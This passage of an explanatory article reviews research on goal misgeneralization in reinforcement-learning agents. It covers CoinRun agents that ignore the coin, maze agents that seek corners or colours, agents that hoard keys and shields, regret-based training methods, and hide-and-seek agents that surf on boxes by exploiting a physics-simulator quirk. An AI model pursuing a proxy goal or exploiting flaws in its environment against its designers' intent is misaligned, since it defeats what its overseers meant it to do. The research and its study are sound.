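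They counted an episode as goal misgeneralization if the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so they also measured how often agents missed an invisible coin. Even agents that had never seen a moved coin in training missed the visible coin less often than the invisible one. Seeing the coin therefore seems to have somewhat influenced where they went, though much less than their tendency to go right.

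The 2 percent result can be reconciled with the argument of Abdel Sadek and colleagues that a small share of distinguishing levels may be too little to correct a proxy goal, because the two cases differ in how much reward the agent loses by following the proxy. An agent that misses every moved coin loses 10 points in 2 percent of levels, or 2 percent of the available reward. The plank-collecting mouse, with one bridged maze in a hundred, loses less than 0.4 percent. An agent that collects more than it needs often loses only the time a short detour takes, not the whole reward, so a few corrective levels may reduce hoarding less than they reduced the proxy behavior in CoinRun.

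One remedy is to select training levels where the agent's regret is high, instead of sampling levels from a fixed distribution as domain randomization does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that agents trained by domain randomization in generated grid worlds showed goal misgeneralization, while methods that select high-regret levels were more robust. If an agent keeps running past moved coins, such a method will give it more levels with moved coins, even if they were rare at first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that nearly minimizes worst-case expected regret can't misgeneralize in this way, but report that current methods don't always find one.

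### The wall that the agent ran through

The CoinRun agent may have learned to run to the right, but it could equally have learned to head for the tall wall at the end of the level. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues used the fact that PPO trains two components together. The *actor* is the policy, which picks the moves. The *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses this estimate to judge whether a move turned out better than expected. After training, only the actor affects what the agent does.

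The researchers first tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

They then made the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should stop there or turn back after passing through. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes, and each time it kept going right and passed through. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, at around step 35.

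So the actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, and neither had learned to target the coin. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy." They add that the actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the right one. The critic's estimates therefore don't reliably predict what an agent will do. For example, if a critic gave high estimates whenever a key was nearby, the actor still might not go out of its way to fetch one.

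The experiment rules out the wall as the actor's destination but provides little evidence about what the actor was doing beyond it. No training level had continued past the wall, and moving right had almost always been the correct choice. An agent that presses "right" by default whenever nothing is in its way would also have gone through all 114 times. It is debatable whether such a default counts as a goal.

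### Agents and devices

This is the question that Langosco and colleagues' comparison of two explanations, based on work by Orseau and colleagues (2018), is meant to settle. Formally, they compare how probable a path τ is for an "agent" pursuing some reward function R and for a "device" following a fixed rule d. Since we don't know which reward function or which rule, we average over all the candidates:

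p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here η is how plausible we consider each candidate before seeing the path. If p_agt is larger than p_dev, the path looks goal-directed.

The researchers tested this in a 20-by-20 grid, treating every accessible square as an equally plausible goal in advance. An agent here heads for its goal but sometimes makes a random move. A device detects only the kind of square directly in front of it (empty, wall, start or goal) and has a fixed response to each kind. Four kinds of square and four possible moves allow only 256 such rules, and the researchers added some random moves to these as well. On open floor, a device detects an empty square whichever way it faces, so it can't turn toward a distant target at the right moment.

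They applied the test to four kinds of path. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Path | Agent explanation | Device explanation | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
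| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the path to the old location, the two numbers differ by about 16, which makes the agent explanation several million times more probable than the device explanation. Both explanations fit the wandering path poorly, but the device explanation fits slightly better. The test therefore gives the intended answer in all four cases. It distinguishes the agent with the wrong goal from the broken one, although both fail to reach the true goal.

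However, the researchers generated these paths by formula to imitate the behaviors they had in mind, rather than taking them from a trained network. The "broken" path, for instance, consists of up to 50 random moves, but if it crosses the memorized route, it follows that route to the end. The results show that the test can recognize clear examples, but not how it would classify the CoinRun agent, because Langosco and colleagues didn't run it on that agent.

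Whether the CoinRun agent counts as a device probably depends on how complicated a device is allowed to be. A rule such as "run right, and jump when something dangerous is close" responds only to what is just ahead, so it is much nearer to a device than to an agent looking for a particular place. The distinction matters little for predicting that the agent will miss the coin, but more for predicting what it would do if the way to the right were blocked. An agent with a destination would look for a detour, while a device might keep pushing against the obstacle.

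### Corners, colors and shapes

A maze is a better test of this, since an agent can't reach a corner of an unfamiliar maze by always pressing the same button. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on versions of Procgen's Maze with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the agents ignored it and found their way to the corner, which looks much more like heading for a destination than repeating an action.

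Langosco and colleagues then weakened the link between the corner and the cheese by placing the cheese at random within a region around the corner. They made this region larger from one training run to the next, up to size 16. Agents trained with a larger region did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But the researchers were somewhat surprised that agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer guaranteed a reward.

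Agents that head for the corner may still detect the cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports that some channels in a maze-solving network track the location of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in other mazes, to see whether they could steer the mouse to where the cheese had been in those mazes. Steering was harder the farther the new location was from the path to the upper right corner. When they used activity from mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, the mouse usually headed for the upper right corner, where the cheese had been in training. Finding that a network represents an object therefore doesn't establish that its behavior aims at that object.

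In another version of the maze, Langosco and colleagues removed location as a cue by training an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. They then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. The agent seemed to have learned to seek a color rather than a shape.

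In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to find out why. They noticed that when the game shrinks its picture to the 64 by 64 pixels the agent receives, lines disappear about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. They therefore redrew the objects and used small mazes without dead ends, which also cut a training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes.

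The researchers then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed. Most of these agents also preferred a yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green instead of red, many of the same agents chose it over the gem, as if they were now following shape.

The way computers store colors mostly explains this result. An image reaches the network as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is stored as red plus green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line through either the red grid or the green one, equally well in training. An agent that relies on red can't detect a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem, while an agent that relies on green detects both objects and may go to the line. Which grid an agent comes to rely on is arbitrary and can change with the random seed.

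This explanation is incomplete. In mazes with a plain black background, an agent's choice between a red and a green line accounted for only 56 percent of the variation in how strongly it preferred the gem to a red line. Occasionally, an agent also behaved unlike the rest. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, though it was as capable as the others. A result from one or a few agents may therefore be a poor guide to how the next agent trained in exactly the same way will behave, whether the behavior is hoarding or a color preference.

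### What remains after further training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such preferences follow any pattern. They trained twelve agents, each to reach one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross or a blue ring. They then trained copies of each agent to reach a second object, which gave them 108 agents in all. They tested every agent in 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Some of these objects had colors and shapes that no agent had trained on.

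To check whether an agent's choices were consistent, they gave each object a score and assumed that the agent chooses object A over object B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

With a difference of 2 between the scores, for example, the agent should choose A about 88 percent of the time. A single list of scores can describe an agent only if its choices are roughly consistent: if it prefers crosses to rings and rings to diamonds, it should also prefer crosses to diamonds. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest. They correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of the test pairs, although training had not required the agents to be consistent about objects they had never been offered together.

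In these experiments, shape influenced the agents' choices more than color did, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had seemed to find. Brown and Young used different objects and a sharper picture, and the results of Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that such details matter. Neither result supports a general rule that agents favor color over shape or shape over color.

Agents trained in two stages still tended to favor features of their first object, even when the second object shared none of them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned to value the new feature less. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences significantly. Brown and Young could predict much of this with a simple model that represents what the agent values as a few numbers and updates them during training.

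Because preferences can persist in this way, training an agent further in levels where hoarding is useless may not completely stop it from hoarding. The agent may learn to go straight for the reward in those levels but keep some of its old preference, which could reappear when it faces a choice that neither stage of training covered. Each stage in these experiments lasted only 3 million steps, though, and a longer second stage might have erased more of what the agent learned in the first.

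## Agents that collect more keys and shields than they can use

Langosco and colleagues built the Keys and Chests environment from an idea that Barnett proposed in 2019, and their agents kept gathering keys after they had enough. The wrong thing these agents pursue is itself a kind of acquisition, whereas an agent that runs past a coin or heads for an empty corner pursues the wrong thing without gathering or holding anything.

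### More keys than chests

The environment is a maze, adapted from Procgen's Heist, with keys and chests scattered around it. An agent picks up a key by walking over it. If it walks over a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. Only opening a chest earns a reward, so keys are instrumental, like the mouse's plank.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. They then tested the agents, without further training, in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where the agents could use at most half of the keys. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The researchers describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

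In the key-rich mazes, the agents collected keys they didn't need before going to the chest. This route is better evidence that they collected too much than their average return is. Their return was much lower than in training, but it could have fallen just because chests were rarer and therefore harder to find.

The agents met chests more often than keys in training, so how often they met each object doesn't explain why they came to value keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that they did so because collecting keys is a "less sparse" goal than opening chests but is still correlated with reward. An agent has to pick up a key before it can open a chest, so an untrained agent moving at random will pick up keys at least as often as it opens chests, and usually more often.

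The shortage of keys also made each one a good predictor of reward. In a training maze with three keys and six chests, the agent can open at most three chests, so its total reward depends on how many keys it finds. It can predict its remaining reward just by counting the keys on the floor and in its possession. In a maze with six keys and three chests, the same count predicts six rewards, though only three are available, and the sixth key seems worth as much as the first.

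Training never taught the agents when to stop collecting keys. No training maze had more keys than chests, so "collect every key" and "collect as many keys as there are chests" led to the same set of keys. Collecting keys matched the true goal less closely than reaching the end of the level did in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end. An agent that gathered keys and ignored chests would have earned nothing, so these agents also had to learn to visit chests.

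The game displays an agent's keys in the top right corner of the screen. Occasionally, an agent tried to collect these displayed keys and spent the rest of the episode on it, leaving chests unopened. Since the agent already had those keys, a simple rule such as "go toward anything that looks like a key" explains the behavior better than a wish to possess keys.

### What a detour costs

The discount factor determines how strongly training discourages needless collecting. With a factor of 0.99, a delay of 70 steps multiplies the value of a reward by 0.99⁷⁰, or about 0.49. An agent that spends 70 steps gathering useless keys before it opens the last chest therefore loses about half of that chest's value.

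Langosco and colleagues, however, used a discount factor of 0.999 in their experiment. With that factor, the same delay reduces the value by only 7 percent (0.999⁷⁰ ≈ 0.93). Even if an agent encountered key-rich mazes in training, such a small penalty would do little to discourage detours.

An agent can lose much more reward by running out of time than by opening a chest late. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later built their own version of Keys and Chests, also with a discount factor of 0.999, in which an episode ends after 128 steps. A chest opened on the last step is still worth 88 percent of one opened on the first, but a chest the agent doesn't reach in time is worth nothing.

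For example, suppose an agent in a maze with three chests fetches only the keys it needs and opens the chests on steps 20, 40 and 60. Its return is

0.999¹⁹ + 0.999³⁹ + 0.999⁵⁹ = 2.89

A hoarding agent spends 70 steps on spare keys before doing the same. It opens two chests on steps 90 and 110, and the episode ends before it reaches the third. Its return is

0.999⁸⁹ + 0.999¹⁰⁹ = 1.81

This is 37 percent less. Without the time limit, the hoarder would have opened the third chest on step 130 and lost only 7 percent.

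Carrying several keys at once can still be efficient. Suppose two chests stand side by side ten steps away, and an agent with one key can fetch a second by delaying its first chest by four steps. If it fetches the second key first, it opens the chests on steps 14 and 15, for a return of 1.973. If it goes straight to the chests, it opens one on step 10, goes back for the other key, and opens the second on step 30, for a return of 1.962. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the best order depends on such trade-offs, and that a short detour for extra keys can be worthwhile. An agent with two keys and two chests ahead of it is planning well, but a third key is surplus unless it lies on the way.

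### Shields after the monsters are gone

Researchers made the keys in Keys and Chests useless by changing the mazes, but in Monster Gridworld, which Shah and colleagues designed, the agent makes its own shields useless by destroying the monsters. The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. It gains 1 point for eating an apple and loses 1 point for running into a monster. If it is holding a shield when it meets a monster, the monster and the shield both disappear and the agent loses no points.

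Monsters chase the agent, and each has a 20 percent chance of moving twice in a turn, so they are hard to outrun. The best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterward.

The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on 200-step episodes. For each training length, they trained ten agents, set aside the best and the worst, and ran each of the other eight for 100 episodes. Because monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, the rule "prefer shields to apples" works about as well for an agent trained on short episodes as "prefer shields to apples while there are monsters."

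In the longer test episodes, the agents often destroyed all the monsters, which removed the reason for collecting shields. Those trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting them anyway, and they ate fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. The researchers had lengthened the episodes without changing the layout or the rules. Agents also change their own environment in the researchers' Tree Gridworld, where they cut down the trees they depend on.

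The 25-step agents didn't ignore apples completely. Shah and colleagues place the learned goal "in the middle of the spectrum" between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters are around. The training episodes contained enough information to tell these goals apart, since the agents sometimes earned points for eating apples but never for picking up shields. But preferring shields too strongly lowered their scores only slightly over 25 steps.

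The agents trained on 100 steps had sometimes been in a grid without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random. That rate is a better baseline than zero, because any agent on its way to an apple will sometimes step on a shield.

The 25-step agents therefore kept collecting shields, including ones they couldn't use, when tested with their policies frozen. New agents trained on longer episodes still collected shields while there were monsters to fight, but didn't learn to collect surplus ones.

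### How a hoarder can pass training

The agents might still have learned to collect too many keys if a few of the training mazes had been rich in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out when training can leave such a mistake uncorrected. A wasteful habit reduces average reward only slightly if the levels that expose it are rare, as the example of the mouse in the bridged maze showed.

Their theorems need a more exact definition of a distinguishing level. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return under the true goal.

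Now scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and define three more quantities:

- α is the share of C-distinguishing levels in training.
- β is their share in deployment, where people use the trained agent.
- ε is the margin by which training may fall short of the best possible average return.

Theorem 1 concerns ordinary training, where the objective is to maximize average return on a fixed distribution of levels. If α is no larger than ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average return in training but, in deployment, pursues the proxy goal optimally and falls more than βC short of the best return under the true goal.

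The proof constructs such a policy. In non-distinguishing levels it pursues the proxy goal, which costs it nothing under the true goal. In distinguishing levels it also pursues the proxy goal, and it can lose at most 1 there, since returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average loss in training is therefore at most

α · 1 + (1 − α) · 0 = α ≤ ε

In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, or more than βC on average.

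We can apply this to the hoarder from the earlier example. The maze has three chests, so dividing returns by three puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. The direct agent earns 0.96 and the hoarder earns 0.60, a difference of 0.36. Suppose that hoarding does not lower the return in key-poor mazes, that 1 percent of the training mazes are key-rich (α = 0.01), and that training gets within 0.02 of the best average return (ε = 0.02). The condition then holds, and the hoarder's average return in training is 0.01 × 0.36, or 0.0036, below the direct agent's. If every maze in deployment is key-rich, the difference is 0.36, a hundred times as large.

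If 10 percent of the training mazes were key-rich, the hoarder would lose 0.036 on average, which exceeds the margin of 0.02, so it would no longer fit. It stops fitting when the share passes about 5.6 percent. The theorem guarantees that a bad policy fits only up to 2 percent, because it allows for a loss as large as 1 in each distinguishing level.

We don't know ε for a real training run, and we can't tell from the theorem which policy within that margin training will produce. In Keys and Chests, training seems to favor the hoarder because keys are an early sign of reward.

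### Looking for the levels where hoarding costs most

Choosing training levels where the agent's regret is high would give a hoarding agent one key-rich maze after another. *Minimax expected regret* is the ideal form of this approach. In symbols, the regret of a policy π in a level θ is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V is the expected return under the true goal, and the maximum is over all possible policies π′. For a mixture of levels Λ, regret is the average over the mixture. The minimax objective is to find the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary chooses the mixture that makes it largest:

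min over π of [ max over Λ of G(π; Λ) ]

In Theorem 2, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of this minimum comes within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever the mixture of levels. This guarantee no longer depends on the share of distinguishing levels in training.

If the agent can see the whole level, some policy could act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels. Our hoarder has a regret of 0.36 in the key-rich maze, so it can't be within 0.02 of the minimum, even if the generator normally produces only one such maze in a million levels.

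If the adversary finds only a mixture within δ of the worst, one version of the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + δ. The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see everything it needs. An agent that must decide how many keys to carry before it knows how many chests there are will sometimes choose wrongly, whatever its policy. Some regret is then unavoidable in certain mixtures, and training may do little to improve the agent's behavior in others.

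The adversary needs to select levels with high regret, not simply low return. If all the chests in a maze are behind solid walls, every agent gets a return of zero, so an adversary that minimizes return can keep choosing that maze and the agent learns nothing. Regret in that maze is also zero, because no agent could have done better. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training methods based on worst-case return, and these failed to produce capable agents in any kind of level.

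For the guarantee to hold, the researchers must be able to train the agent on distinguishing levels, and the reward in those levels must be correct. The second condition is easy to meet when the reward is for opening a chest. In more complicated settings, a designer who didn't anticipate an unusual situation may also have specified the wrong reward for it.

### Three keys and ten chests, then the reverse

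Abdel Sadek and colleagues used one generator to make key-poor mazes, with 3 keys and 10 chests, and another to make key-rich mazes, with 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind, so fewer possible rewards wouldn't explain a lower return in key-rich mazes. Each maze was a 13-by-13 grid in which every square had a 25 percent chance of being a wall.

In the key-poor mazes, an agent that values keys for themselves behaves almost the same as one that values opening chests. The agent that values keys may gather all three before opening a chest, even when opening one sooner would be better. But once it has no more keys to look for, it opens chests anyway, since they are everywhere.

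The researchers trained agents for 400 million steps on mixtures of the two kinds of maze, in which the share of key-rich mazes (α) ranged from 0.001 to 10 percent. They also trained some agents on only one kind, and they tested every agent on 256 key-rich mazes. Agents trained with domain randomization collected too many keys when α was below about 10 percent.

The researchers checked whether the agents had simply become incompetent. Agents from all the mixtures did well in key-poor mazes. In key-rich mazes, the researchers also measured the average number of keys an agent held over the episode. There were at most three chests to open, so holding more than three keys suggests that an agent is putting too much effort into collecting them. Agents with lower returns held more keys.

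Langosco and colleagues' agents may have collected too many keys because the picture they were shown made keys already collected look like keys still to be collected. In this version, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave their agents a separate grid of ones and zeros for each kind of information, with keys on the floor in one grid and keys in hand in another. The agents still collected too many, so confusion about the display wasn't necessary for hoarding.

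Ten percent is a high threshold compared with CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2 percent of levels had greatly reduced the mistake. This fits the idea that mistakes are harder to correct when they lose the agent less reward, but lost reward can't be the only thing that determines how many corrective levels an agent needs. The study that found the 10 percent threshold also tested two environments in which a mouse looks for cheese. In one, the mouse learned to go to a corner where the cheese usually was, and domain randomization also needed about 10 percent of distinguishing levels to correct it. In the other, the mouse learned to go to a dish that usually had the cheese on it, and 1 percent was enough. Going to an empty dish ends the episode and going to an empty corner doesn't, but the mouse can lose its whole reward through either mistake.

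### Mixed results from regret-based training

A computer can't search every mixture of levels for the worst one, so researchers use approximations. In methods called *regret-based unsupervised environment design*, an adversary keeps adjusting the training levels to find those where the agent's regret is high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two of these methods.

*Prioritized level replay*, or PLR, keeps a store of levels, 4,096 in this experiment. In about two rounds out of three, it generates new levels and estimates the agent's regret on them without training the agent. In the other rounds, the agent trains on levels from the store. PLR keeps only the levels with the highest estimated regret. It can give an agent more practice on a rare key-rich maze, but only after the generator happens to produce one.

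*ACCEL* ("adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels") also makes altered copies of the levels the agent has just trained on, and stores the copies where regret is high. In the main experiments, each copy received twelve small random edits, such as adding a wall or moving a key, but the numbers of keys and chests never changed. Editing could therefore produce many key-rich mazes from one, but couldn't make a key-poor maze key-rich.

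Both methods estimate regret, which depends on the best possible return in a level. The researchers compared two ways of finding that return. The practical way is to use the highest return any version of the agent has achieved on that level during training. The other is to calculate the true best return, which is feasible only in a small world like this one.

For Keys and Chests, the program checks every order in which the agent could use three keys to open three chests. In a key-poor maze, there are 6 orders for the three keys, 720 ordered selections of three of the ten chests, and 5 ways to interleave keys and chests so that the agent always has a key when it reaches a chest. This gives 21,600 sequences, the same number as in a key-rich maze. The program finds the shortest path for each sequence and takes the best return.

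When ACCEL used the true best return, its agents avoided excessive key-collecting at every positive share of key-rich mazes the researchers tested, including one in 100,000. With domain randomization, about one in ten mazes had to be key-rich for agents to avoid it.

With the practical estimate of regret, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests. The estimate fails when an agent has never played a level well. Suppose an agent in a key-rich maze always spends so much time collecting keys that it opens only one chest. Ignoring the discount, its best return so far and its average return are both 1, so its estimated regret is zero. Its true regret is 2, because it could have opened three chests. In a key-poor maze, the same agent has once opened three chests and opens two on average, so its estimated regret is 1. The adversary therefore keeps the key-poor maze and drops the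 key-rich one, where hoarding lowers the agent's return.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain the poor result in much this way. With only three chests in the maze, an agent is unlikely to reach a high return by luck, so the practical estimate is too low in the mazes where the agent most needs practice. PLR had the same bias, but less severely. ACCEL probably did worse because copying and editing levels filled its store with more of the wrong mazes.

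In the two cheese environments, both methods chose distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them, even with the practical estimate. This usually corrected the agents at shares of these levels where domain randomization failed. Regret-based training can therefore find and correct a rare mistake, but in the environment that involves collecting things, it did so reliably only with information that researchers wouldn't normally have.

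The researchers also tried a version of ACCEL whose edits could change the numbers of keys and chests, making a maze key-poor or key-rich with equal probability. This version could fill its store with key-rich mazes even when the original generator never made any. This is useful if designers can describe a wide range of possible environments but don't know which ones matter. However, it helps only if the possible edits include the relevant change, and here the researchers had built that change in.

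### A drive or a habit

An agent that takes ten keys for three chests may have a *drive to acquire*, meaning it values having things whether or not they are useful. Or it may just have a *habit* of fetching keys, which its training environments never penalized.

How the behavior arose doesn't settle whether it is a drive or a habit, because a training distribution that rarely penalizes acquisition could produce either. Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to people, whom evolution selected for leaving descendants but who care more about things like food and love. People's appetite for rich food is a drive in the ordinary sense, and they presumably have it because eating such food usually helped their ancestors. However, the drive and habit explanations predict different behavior in new situations.

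| Situation | Drive to acquire | Habit of fetching keys |
|---|---|---|
| The maze contains gems that have no use | The agent collects gems as well as keys | The agent ignores gems unless they resemble keys |
| Opening a chest would use up the agent's last key | The agent may keep the key | The agent opens the chest |
| The screen displays keys the agent already has | The agent looks for new keys | The agent may go toward the displayed keys |
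| Training includes many levels where extra keys are costly | The agent stops in those levels but may start again in other kinds | The agent mostly stops wherever it can see that keys outnumber chests |

The available evidence suggests that the agents collect extra keys out of habit. Those that tried to collect the keys displayed on the screen were responding to how a key looks rather than to a shortage of keys. Agents also kept opening chests, although each chest used up a key. This is weaker evidence, because training had rewarded opening chests so consistently that the reward could have outweighed a preference for keeping keys.

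Monster Gridworld provides some evidence about whether training tends to produce a general drive. The agents trained on longer episodes had collected shields as often as they needed to, and could have come to value shields for their own sake. But once there were no monsters, they picked up no more shields than they would have by moving at random. They had apples to collect instead, so a weak preference for shields might not have shown. A grid containing only shields would be a more sensitive test.

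Another result suggests that agents adapt to whatever is scarce in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that agents trained only on key-rich mazes did worse in key-poor ones than agents trained on any other mixture. We can't tell from the return alone what these agents did wrong. But it seems likely that each group learned a rule suited to the balance of keys and chests it had seen. If training had generally taught agents how many keys they needed, we would expect them to do well in both kinds of maze.

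Caution isn't a good explanation for the extra keys either. In the version of the game that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, the agent can see every chest in the maze from the start, so it doesn't need spare keys in case it finds more chests later.

The agents found their way to keys through mazes they had never seen, which takes skill, and they did so even when it delayed their reward. Their behavior therefore counts as goal misgeneralization even if it is only a habit, though "habit" here doesn't mean a fixed series of moves. The habit explanation predicts the behavior in fewer situations, but an agent with this habit still takes things it can't use.

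We also can't tell from these experiments how often such habits arise. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples reveal little about how likely it is in practice. The same applies to Keys and Chests, where the researchers chose a training distribution with no spare keys.

The first row of the table would be the most informative to test, because neither game contains a useless object that agents could collect for its own sake. Brown and Young's maze agents chose among unfamiliar objects partly by their resemblance to objects from training. If key-collecting agents are similar, they should collect gems that have the shape or color of a key and mostly ignore other gems. If an agent collected every kind of gem while there were chests nearby that it could open, its behavior would be much harder to explain as a habit.

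## Hide-and-seek: control of objects that depends on the details of the world

In Keys and Chests the agent is alone in its maze, so whether a key is worth having depends only on how many chests are left. When agents compete, an object that is useless to one side can still be worth controlling, because the other side might use it. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which teams of agents played hide-and-seek. The agents learned to barricade themselves behind boxes and to lock away objects that their opponents could use. They earned points only for seeing their opponents or staying out of sight, so people often cite the experiment as a case of acquisition without a built-in drive to acquire.

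### The rules

The game takes place in a simulated arena with realistic physics. Each episode has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two ramps and three to nine boxes, at least three of them elongated. The program places walls and rooms at random.

An episode lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase, in which the seekers can't move and nobody scores. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gains 1 point if the whole team is out of sight and loses 1 point if a seeker can see any of them. Each seeker gets the opposite score. The only other reward is a penalty of 10 for going too far outside the arena.

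An agent can move, grab the nearest object and drag it along, or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it, so locking gives that team control over where the object stays, but the other team can still climb on it.

The agents trained with PPO by playing against each other. Whenever one team found a better strategy, the other faced a harder task. Baker and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an *autocurriculum*, and it had six stages. They give approximate episode counts for stages 2 to 5, and Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* gives the count for stage 6.

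| Stage | What the agents learn | Episodes of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | Early in training |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them and hide inside | 25 million |
| 3. Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defense | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there | 110 million |
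| 5. Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort | 380 million |
| 6. Surf defense | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | 458 million |

### Locking away the ramps

In stage 4, the hiders use part of the preparation phase to drag both ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. They build their fort at a safe distance. The hiders control the ramps, which aren't part of the fort, only to keep the seekers from moving them.

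The rules make locking ramps very worthwhile. If the hiders stay out of sight for all 144 scored steps, each earns 144 points. If they leave a ramp loose, and a seeker uses it to jump into the fort after 50 steps and keeps them in view, each gains 50 points and loses 94, for a total of −44, which is 188 points lower. Locking the ramp before scoring started would not have lost them any points, although it would have left less time for building.

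### Locking every box

The seekers responded by bringing a box to the edge of the arena, next to a locked ramp. A seeker then climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box, and "surfed" on it to the fort. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes first, including those they didn't need for the fort.

Locking the spare boxes helped the hiders defend their fort, because a seeker could use any loose box to get over the walls. Someone who only counted locked objects could mistake this for hoarding. In an arena with nine boxes and two ramps, a lone hider has fewer than nine steps per object to lock everything before the seekers can move. Teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. Baker and colleagues think that smaller teams often ran out of time, which would explain why the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they discovered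 this defense.

### A rule about movement

Box surfing is possible because the simulation moves an agent by applying a force to its body, whether or not it is standing on the ground. If the agent is on top of a box and grabbing it, the box moves too. A person standing on a crate can't drag it across the floor this way. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes surfing as exploiting a bug in the physics simulator.

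Baker and colleagues didn't train agents without this rule, but training would probably have ended at stage 4, ramp defense, which they had expected to be the last stage. A seeker on top of a box would have been stranded there, so loose boxes would no longer have threatened the fort, and locking them would only have taken time away from building. The hiders would still have had to deal with the ramps and lock the boxes in the fort's walls, which the seekers could otherwise drag away. Training might have continued past stage 4 if the seekers had found some other use for loose boxes, such as lining them up as a bridge from a ramp to the fort.

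If this is right, the most extensive control of objects in the experiment is a response to a quirk of the simulator. The ramp defense depends on the more ordinary fact that a ramp helps anyone get over a wall.

### Arenas with less variety

Baker and colleagues trained new agents in less random versions of the arena. They kept the batch size, the amount of experience used for each network update, the same throughout.

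| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

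Where the agents reached four stages, they presumably stopped at ramp defense and didn't learn to surf on boxes or lock spare ones. Where they reached only two, the ramps never became important, so the hiders had no reason to lock them away. In two of these three arenas, the hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields instead of building proper forts.

Baker and colleagues conclude that the sequence is fairly robust as long as training includes enough random variation. But the results may have more to do with walls than with variety. Limiting the teams to one agent and fixing the number and shapes of the boxes didn't change the number of stages while there were random walls, but removing the walls did. Besides adding variety, walls make shelters easier to build, since a hider in a room only has to block the doorway, while a hider in an open arena has to enclose itself on every side.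 Three hiders can do this more easily than one, which might be why the mixed teams still reached stage 4 without walls and the lone hiders didn't.

An arena whose walls are always in the same place would help separate these explanations. Baker and colleagues' simpler "quadrant" arena comes close. It has a single room in one corner with fixed interior walls, and only the positions of the doors change between episodes. Agents trained there also learned ramp defense. This fits the idea that hiders need something to build against, although the quadrant differs from the main arena in other ways.

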